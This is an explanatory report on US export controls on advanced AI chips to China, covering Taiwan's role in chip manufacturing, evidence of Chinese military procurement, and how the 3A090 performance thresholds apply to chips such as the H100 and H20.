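# US Export Controls on AI Chips to China and Taiwan's Semiconductor Ties to the United States

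## How is an AI chip made, and why does so much of it happen in Taiwan?

American export controls require companies to get the US government's permission before they send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines used to make them. The Biden administration introduced the controls in 2022, and officials have tightened and loosened them several times since. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Taiwan's chip industry relies in turn on American customers and technology. China claims Taiwan as its territory.

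### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many calculations at the same time. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia released in 1999 for video games. Drawing a game means repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. A neural network, the type of program behind today's AI, also requires a vast number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Its success persuaded Nvidia to shift its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

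Large AI systems need a great many of these chips. Nvidia says in the *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report that customers can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as one giant computer. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes a roughly fixed amount of calculation for a given model size and dataset, so it takes longer with fewer chips. If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, the job takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips finishes in about a month, while one with 10,000 needs more than nine months, by which time competitors may have moved ahead. The developer with fewer chips can wait, train a smaller model or look for a method that needs less computation, and much of the argument about the controls concerns how far better methods can make up for missing chips.

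AI companies still need chips after training a model. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, uses some accelerator time for every answer, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses much more. A company with too few chips has to turn users away, slow its service or offer a smaller model.

### From California to a server rack

Nvidia, which has its headquarters in Santa Clara, designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Of its roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 work in research and development. They use specialised design software to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. American companies earn 68 percent of the world's revenue from such software and the ready-made circuit designs that go with it, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston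 Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's lobby.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Nvidia uses two foundries, South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes its leading AI chips. In a TSMC fab, or chip factory, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a film of material and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface. This cycle repeats many times over several months before the wafer is ready to be cut into separate chips.

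Few companies can supply the machines. Varadarajan and colleagues counted more than 50 types of equipment in a market worth $110 billion a year. ASML of the Netherlands had 87 percent of the lithography market. Two American companies and one Japanese company together held 70 to 80 percent of the markets for machines that deposit material and for those that remove it and clean the wafer. Several of the leading suppliers of chemicals and other materials are also in Japan.

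An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because its processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and send it data over a very wide connection. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and from Micron of the United States. The processor and memory stacks are then joined into one working unit, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia uses a packaging technique developed by TSMC called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the parts next to each other on a base with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board could hold. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay finished AI chips even when the foundry has delivered the processors. In December 2026, ABC News reported that both were struggling to keep pace with demand.

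Contract manufacturers then put the chips into servers. Nvidia names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, along with Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand. Customers often receive a whole cabinet, such as an Nvidia system that combines 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled design.

### Process nodes and the two kinds of light

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm), millionths of a millimetre. A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors into the same area and generally delivers more calculation per watt. The number no longer measures any particular feature of the chip. Intel, for example, relabelled an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*). The industry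 commonly calls everything below 10 nm "advanced".

Progress from node to node has depended heavily on the light inside the lithography machine. A standard formula, the Rayleigh equation, gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower with better masks, chemicals and software. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use lasers with wavelengths of 248 or 193 nm. The 193 nm machines can print features as small as 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and the standard models, with an aperture of 0.33, can print features as small as 13 nm. ASML's latest models raise the aperture to 0.55. With the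 same k₁, the formula gives about 7.8 nm, close to the 8 nm the company advertises.

EUV light is hard to make. Inside the machine, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 0.025 millimetres across, at 70 metres a second. One laser pulse flattens a droplet, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology, and no other company sells it.

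A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips. Because the 193 nm light in DUV machines is much coarser than the pattern it has to print, engineers split one layer into several patterns, each with its own mask, and expose the wafer repeatedly. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es) describes this repeated patterning as the problem that drove the industry towards EUV. Every extra pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment, so fewer good chips come off each wafer. Chinese chipmakers, which cannot buy EUV machines under the present controls, have had to work this way. Fabs with EUV use it for the most intricate layers and still print the rest with DUV.

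### How much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan

Taiwanese firms earn about 60 percent of the world's foundry revenue and make over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*.

The 60 percent figure is out of date. It fits about 2022, when Taiwan had nearly 60 percent and TSMC alone nearly 55, according to the East Asian Institute (2023), a research centre in Singapore. Demand for AI chips has since pushed the share much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned almost $40.2 billion, or 72.5 percent of all foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung, in second place, had 5.9 percent. The three other Taiwanese companies in TrendForce's top ten bring Taiwan's total to about 78 percent, which matches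 the figure Taiwan's representative in Singapore gives in *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). These shares are counted by company, so they include what TSMC makes in its factories abroad.

The 90 percent figure is harder to pin down because it depends on which chips count as "most advanced." An early version came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in April 2021 placed 92 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. The data behind such charts date from 2019, as Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* shows. For 2022, Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan at only 69 percent of capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm, with South Korea at 31 percent and the United States at zero. Such a steep fall in three years is probably due partly to changes in how capacity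 was counted. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that TrendForce, looking only at foundry work at 7, 5 and 3 nm, gave Taiwan 80 percent in May 2023 and forecast a drop to 66 percent by 2026.

Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, wrote that TSMC alone makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. That may well be right for the few newest nodes, but not for everything below 10 nm, by the 2022 count. TSMC now has competition even at the newest node, as Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's position is clearer in AI accelerators, which mainly use its 5, 4 and 3 nm processes. TrendForce found those production lines fully booked.

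### Why the work is hard to move

Chip manufacturing began shifting from North America to East Asia in the 1980s. South Korea specialised in memory and Taiwan in foundry work, which means making chips that other companies design. A designer such as Nvidia avoided the cost of a factory, and a foundry could keep its expensive machines busy with orders from many designers. Those orders also gave foundries experience. A new process at first yields many faulty chips, and engineers raise the proportion of good ones by tracing defects across thousands of wafers and adjusting hundreds of steps. A rival can buy much of the same equipment, but it has to gain that experience on its own production line.

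Suppliers have also gathered around the fabs. ASML opened a centre in Taiwan to train people to run EUV machines for TSMC. The American materials company Entegris has been building a $500 million plant in the southern city of Kaohsiung to supply chemicals for nodes below 10 nm. Suppliers of bulky or widely available materials, such as industrial gases, tend to follow new fabs. Makers of the most specialised materials, such as EUV photoresist, are more reluctant because they worry about leaking trade secrets and keeping quality up far from their main plants.

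Investment can move some of this production out of Taiwan, but slowly. A new fab can take five years or more to start production, and costs are higher in the United States than in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that TSMC has reported trouble in Arizona with labour laws, equipment maintenance and shortages of skilled staff, although the company has kept expanding its plans there. Nvidia is also expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America, and told investors that the pace will depend on how quickly local manufacturers can increase output.

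A country that tried to make chips entirely at home would pay much more for them. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that chips cost 35 to 65 percent less than they would if each region had its own complete supply chain. The chip industry co-sponsored the estimate and has an interest in open trade, but it is hard to dispute that self-sufficiency would raise costs. The same study found at least 50 points in the supply chain where a single region held more than 65 percent of the market. Some of those points are in the United States, and a government that controls a step others can't easily replace can deny them access to it.

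### Permission to export

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. This permission is called an export licence, and it usually covers a particular sale to a particular customer. American rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

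A licence requirement can amount to a ban or allow some exports, depending largely on how officials treat applications. They normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but weigh each one on its merits under case-by-case review. They can also attach conditions to a licence. In February 2026 Nvidia obtained a licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States.

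Some controls depend on the product and its destination. An AI chip above a certain level of performance needs a licence to go to China, whoever the buyer is. Other controls depend on the buyer. The main one is the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. BIS first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. It now covers anyone whom officials reasonably believe to be acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of doing so, even if they haven't broken any export rule.

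Each entry on the Entity List states which goods need a licence and how officials will judge applications, usually with a presumption of denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Entity List FAQs*, 2016, last updated November 2025). For many listed organisations, the requirement covers everything subject to American export rules, including items that anyone else in the same country could buy without a licence. Exporters who ignore it risk civil or criminal penalties. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which organisations to add or remove.

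The list has a well-known gap. It covers the organisation it names and that organisation's branches, but does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries. A seller may therefore be free to supply a subsidiary, provided that the goods do not end up with the listed parent. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended it that November for a year. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

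## What are the export controls meant to prevent?

The present controls date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mostly military reasons for the rule. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. BIS said China was also using it to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS restricted chipmaking machines as well to prevent China from making the restricted chips itself.

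Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, described the goal narrowly in the bureau's 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. He said he wanted to keep sensitive technology with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services.

The White House had already announced a broader aim. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that even before this shift, officials could block exports that would erode an American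 advantage in commercial technology with possible military uses.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this thinking to AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models in order to surpass the American military. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* interpreted the revised rule as largely targeting "frontier" models, the most capable ones. In remarks carried by a trade newsletter, WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*, Kendler, a senior BIS official, said this was meant to limit China's access to dangerous capabilities that future models might have and to keep a relative advantage over China. The United States can keep a relative advantage by advancing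 faster, but a policy of denying China a particular capability fails once a Chinese developer reaches it, however far ahead American companies are.

Politicians still cite both the military and the race for better AI. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at a hearing on 3 December 2026. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of a "race to control machine intelligence" that someone would win. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had not come across any American who thought the Chinese military should be allowed to use American AI against the United States.

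### Sixteen chips or a hundred thousand

Keeping chips from the military and slowing frontier AI call for different rules, because they involve very different numbers of chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports that in May 2025 a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run two Chinese language models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. At two bytes per parameter, the two models fill about 204 gigabytes. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen are more than enough to run both. At the speed assumed in the previous section, the same sixteen chips would take almost 500 years to complete a training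 run of 10²⁶ operations, so they would be useless for training a frontier model.

Some military work needs more computing power. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or 10,000 processor cores running for about six weeks. It also required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Even that job needs far less computing power than training a frontier AI model.

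A government that wants to keep chips from an army has to worry about every small shipment and who ends up with it. It needs blacklists, inspections and perhaps a way of tracking individual chips, but it can leave most civilian trade alone. If the goal is instead to slow frontier training, the government can tolerate small leaks, since 1,000 smuggled chips would still need about eight years for the same run. But it must limit the total computing power available to China's civilian AI companies, even those with no military ties, including what they rent abroad.

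American rules have drawn on both approaches. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that its AI diffusion framework concerned the most advanced models and "large clusters" of chips (Supply Chain Connect, *BIS Introduces New AI Export Restrictions*). The framework was a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration later dropped. When BIS opened the way for some H200 sales to China in January 2026, it still cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But several of its conditions concerned who would use the chips. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, and sellers needed safeguards against remote use by the military or by organisations on the Entity List. Such screening may keep chips from the PLA, but it doesn't stop an approved civilian company from training a frontier model on them.

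The newest rule, from November 2026, fits the frontier aim better. A data centre abroad now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to any company headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is based, and it applies without proof of a military connection.

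### Why military buyers are hard to pick out

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers that separate civilian research and industry from the armed forces. BIS gave this as a reason for going beyond its older controls in 2022. Those controls generally restricted what Americans could do only if they knew they were contributing to a prohibited weapons programme. Military-civil fusion made this harder to know, so the new rule required a licence for helping China produce the most advanced chips even when the person involved could not determine the chips' final use.

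It is hard to tell from an AI chip what it will be used for. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the American research group C4ADS, notes that China wants advanced AI chips for commercial and medical purposes as well as for its military and for surveillance of minorities and dissidents.

The PLA also buys much of its AI from companies outside the traditional arms industry. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that China's big defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology. An earlier CSET study of military contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found newer vendors and research institutions taking an active part, though it could not tell whether the official military-civil fusion policy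 was the cause. The more suppliers the PLA has, the less the United States gains by blacklisting the best-known arms companies.

Some of these suppliers have a formal relationship with Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's public directory of Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that some partners had won contracts from defence-linked buyers, including a PLA unit and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities known for military research. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

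### Evidence from purchase records

Much of the public evidence about military buying comes from notices in which Chinese institutions ask for bids or announce a winner. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022, examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had issued in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, including GPUs and some programmable and custom-built chips. American companies, among them Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD), had designed nearly all of the chips. The report found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

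The count of 97 is small and surely too low, because secret purchases do not appear in public records. The PLA also often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which used American chips of their own. Because buyers were hard to trace, CSET recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, an approach BIS adopted later that year. CSET also warned that a complete embargo on AI chips could alienate allies and damage the American chip industry.

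Later studies drew on many more records. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find over 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset by hand. They found requests for tools to detect American ships and submarines, to make deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One system, apparently for guarding military sites, had to store at least five million faces. Outside researchers would struggle to check these findings because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

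The wider collection that McFaul and Bresnick used, which runs to 2026, includes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware, only some of which was legal to export.

The largest claims about actual buying come from WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm. Its report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), used more than 3,800 military and government records to trace a network of 374 organisations, from PLA units to shell companies. It concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not cut off the military's access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reported that about 500 of the records concerned attempts by military units to get the chips. Those records cover 2019 to 2025, which includes years when such sales were still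 largely legal, and an attempt did not necessarily lead to a delivery.

In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000). The university works on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Reuters found the purchase in a review of 26 Chinese records, published in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). In January the university's cybersecurity school had also signed two seven-month contracts, worth about $65,000 each, to adapt and train AI models on servers with eight H200s apiece.

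This is good evidence that a blacklisted institution can get restricted chips through domestic sellers. It is weaker evidence of military use, since the two purchased H200s were for the university's management school. The records also contain little about where the chips came from.

The Entity List can also apply to more ordinary products. Radio Free Asia's *（独家）美国列管的“济南超算中心” 今年仍采购英伟达AI产品* (2026) reports that a blacklisted supercomputing centre in Jinan bought equipment this year in a deal that listed Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, and its DGX Spark, a desktop computer.

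### Chinese models in military hands

The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models on Nvidia hardware and lets anyone download them. The PLA requested tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over about six months in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

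McFaul and Bresnick describe several such requests. A military unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for using it in translation, flight path analysis and image comparison.

These requests are the best argument for treating frontier AI as a military matter. No blacklist can keep the PLA from downloading an open model. If China's leading models come from civilian companies, as McFaul and Bresnick believe, then limiting those companies' chips should eventually leave the PLA with weaker models too. But the PLA can also download open models from other countries, and restricting chip sales to China doesn't make those models weaker.

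### Nvidia's and Beijing's replies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. Some evidence supports the first claim. Many of the PLA's notices require domestic technology, and Beijing has told Chinese AI companies to use fewer foreign chips. But PLA units have kept asking for Nvidia products by name, and Costello found that American chips were often disguised in records as part of "domestic" servers.

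Huang's second point is harder to dismiss. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a congressional commission's annual report, according to which Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trail the best from Nvidia and AMD. But a laboratory that needs sixteen chips could probably manage with slower ones, or with more of them. Chinese chips are a poorer substitute in frontier training, which requires far more chips.

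After the October 2022 rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its dominance in technology. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead partly supports that accusation, but the accusation does not address the evidence from the PLA's own notices.

It is still unknown how much American chips have improved China's forces. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects they found had produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA had adopted it. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, say they cannot establish from their documents how extensively the PLA uses American chips. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings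 from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon assesses that China is investing in military AI but is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for the "intelligentized warfare" described in its doctrine.

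## How does the law decide which AI chips China may buy?

American officials often can't tell which Chinese buyers work with the military, so their main rule starts with the chip. The Commerce Control List, a catalogue of products that need a licence for at least some destinations, covers powerful processors under entry 3A090. An exporter first checks whether a chip's specifications fit that entry, then where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. If these checks show that the sale needs a licence, officials decide whether to approve it.

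The entry applies to GPUs, custom AI chips and several other kinds of processor, whatever their makers call them. Exporters can't avoid the controls by putting the chip in a server, because in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs to nine entries on the list to cover products that contain such chips.

### Two measurements

The full wording of 3A090 is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It relies on two quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

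TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter can apply the formula by multiplying the advertised number of operations, in trillions per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input.

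The bit length matters because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

The second quantity is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

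The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat, but excludes memory dies. Foundries generally adopted these transistors at the 16 and 14 nm nodes.

### The thresholds

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
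| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These limits date from October 2023, and BIS listed no change to them when it summarised its November 2026 rule.

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which frees most gaming cards. For a gaming card above that limit, an exporter may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised in 2024. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS can clear the shipment or require a licence. The exception is also open to data-centre chips in 3A090.b but not to those in 3A090.a, which makes paragraph a much stricter.

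Nvidia's RTX 5090, the gaming card listed in the Jinan supercomputing centre's purchase, has a TPP of about 6,700. Nvidia made the slower RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750, for Chinese gamers. The Jinan deal also exposes a weakness in the exemption, which depends on the market the maker intended, even though a computing centre can buy gaming cards too.

The TPP calculation normally uses the manufacturer's advertised figures, but a foundry can't rely on them when it doesn't know the designer. When it ships an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for the specifications, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*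 (2026), the November rule, gave designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia rates the main server version of its H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its brochures also list twice that speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule counts only ordinary, "dense" calculations. The chip's die measures 814 square millimetres.

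TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H100 is a data-centre chip with more than three times the TPP that 3A090.a allows, so it needs a licence to go to China.

The density test stops Nvidia from getting round this by dividing the chip. If it cut the design into five equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,170, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall under the second row of the table. Ten parts would avoid the test, because each would have a TPP of about 1,583 and the test does not apply to data-centre chips below 1,600. The buyer would then have to use ten small chips in place of one and lose time moving data between them.

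Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die of the same size:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, so the third row does not apply. The density is below 3.2, so the fourth does not apply either, and the chip is well below both limits in 3A090.a. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence under the 2023 test.

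The H20 is an H100 die with much of its processing capacity switched off. This lowers the TPP but leaves the area unchanged, so the density falls too. The rule in effect required Nvidia to use a large, expensive die for a slow chip, because a die of 740 square millimetres or less with the same performance would have reached a density of 3.2 and come under 3A090.b.

### From the A800 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the original test in October 2022. It covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It had no density measure. This speed of data exchange matters in training because thousands of chips work on one model and keep sharing their results. A chip that fell below either threshold could be placed in a lower class, 3A991.p, which began at 8 trillion operations a second,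 according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Exporters could generally send chips in that class to China without a licence, except to restricted buyers.

Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the H100's links in the same way to produce the H800.

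In October 2023 BIS replaced the old test, including its limit on link speed, with the present thresholds. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described the package as closing loopholes in the first rule. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia turned to the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Caught by 2022 test | Caught by 2023 test |
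|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

Once BIS stopped counting link speed, Nvidia restored fast links to the chips it sold to Chinese customers. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, since neither test measured memory speed.

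### Why memory matters

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory, often limits how fast a model answers users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes, and an H20 needs 17.5. The calculation, roughly 140 billion operations, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. With a single user, the H20 could therefore produce up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48, although the H100 has almost seven times the processing power.

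The H100 is faster when there are many users. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to work out the next token for everyone, so each extra user adds calculations but no extra reading of parameters. In this simplified case, the processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. With 200 users, each token would take about 95 milliseconds on the H20 and still 21 on the H100. In real services, long conversations favour the H20 because the chip must also read stored intermediate results for each user, while long prompts favour the H100 because a chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once.

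BIS controls memory in a separate paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. It doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy HBM separately could therefore still get it inside an H20.

### Do fixed limits just invite redesign?

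Chip designers can design products to comply with a published limit, and Nvidia has done so repeatedly. The usual defense of the limits is that the redesigned chips are still weaker, but the strength of that defense depends on what the designer had to give up.

The export rule worked poorly for the A800 and H800, because Chinese developers kept all the processing power and lost some link speed, which good engineering can partly make up for. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

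The H20 gave up far more, about 85 percent of the H100's processing power. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 100,000 H100s a month would take the same number of H20s more than six months, assuming both chips run equally close to their peak speeds. A developer could instead buy almost seven times as many H20s, since the test limits the power of each chip and sets no limit on how many a customer may buy. That would cost much more in chips, electricity and data-centre space, but a rich company could do some of it. For training, the 2023 test therefore imposed a real handicap without setting a ceiling. (BIS did adopt a total in November 2026, but for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely: 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s.)

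The reply is weakest for chips used to answer users' queries, as the memory figures show. The US government seems to have reached a similar view. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, though it later agreed to approve sales in return for a share of the revenue.

That episode also shows the value of fixed thresholds, which let a company calculate in advance whether a chip complies and plan production accordingly. Nvidia had followed the published test and still lost the right to ship freely. If officials can stop any chip they find too useful, they can close gaps quickly, but chipmakers have less reason to rely on the published thresholds.

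Fixed limits also become more restrictive as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly fifteen times the H20's. If the limits don't change, the best chip that China can buy without a licence will fall further behind the best one sold elsewhere, and a growing number of ordinary products will exceed the limits, as the RTX 5090 already does.

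### Where the buyer's parent company is based

Exporters next look at the destination. American export rules sort countries into lettered groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. Exporters also need licences for many countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4.

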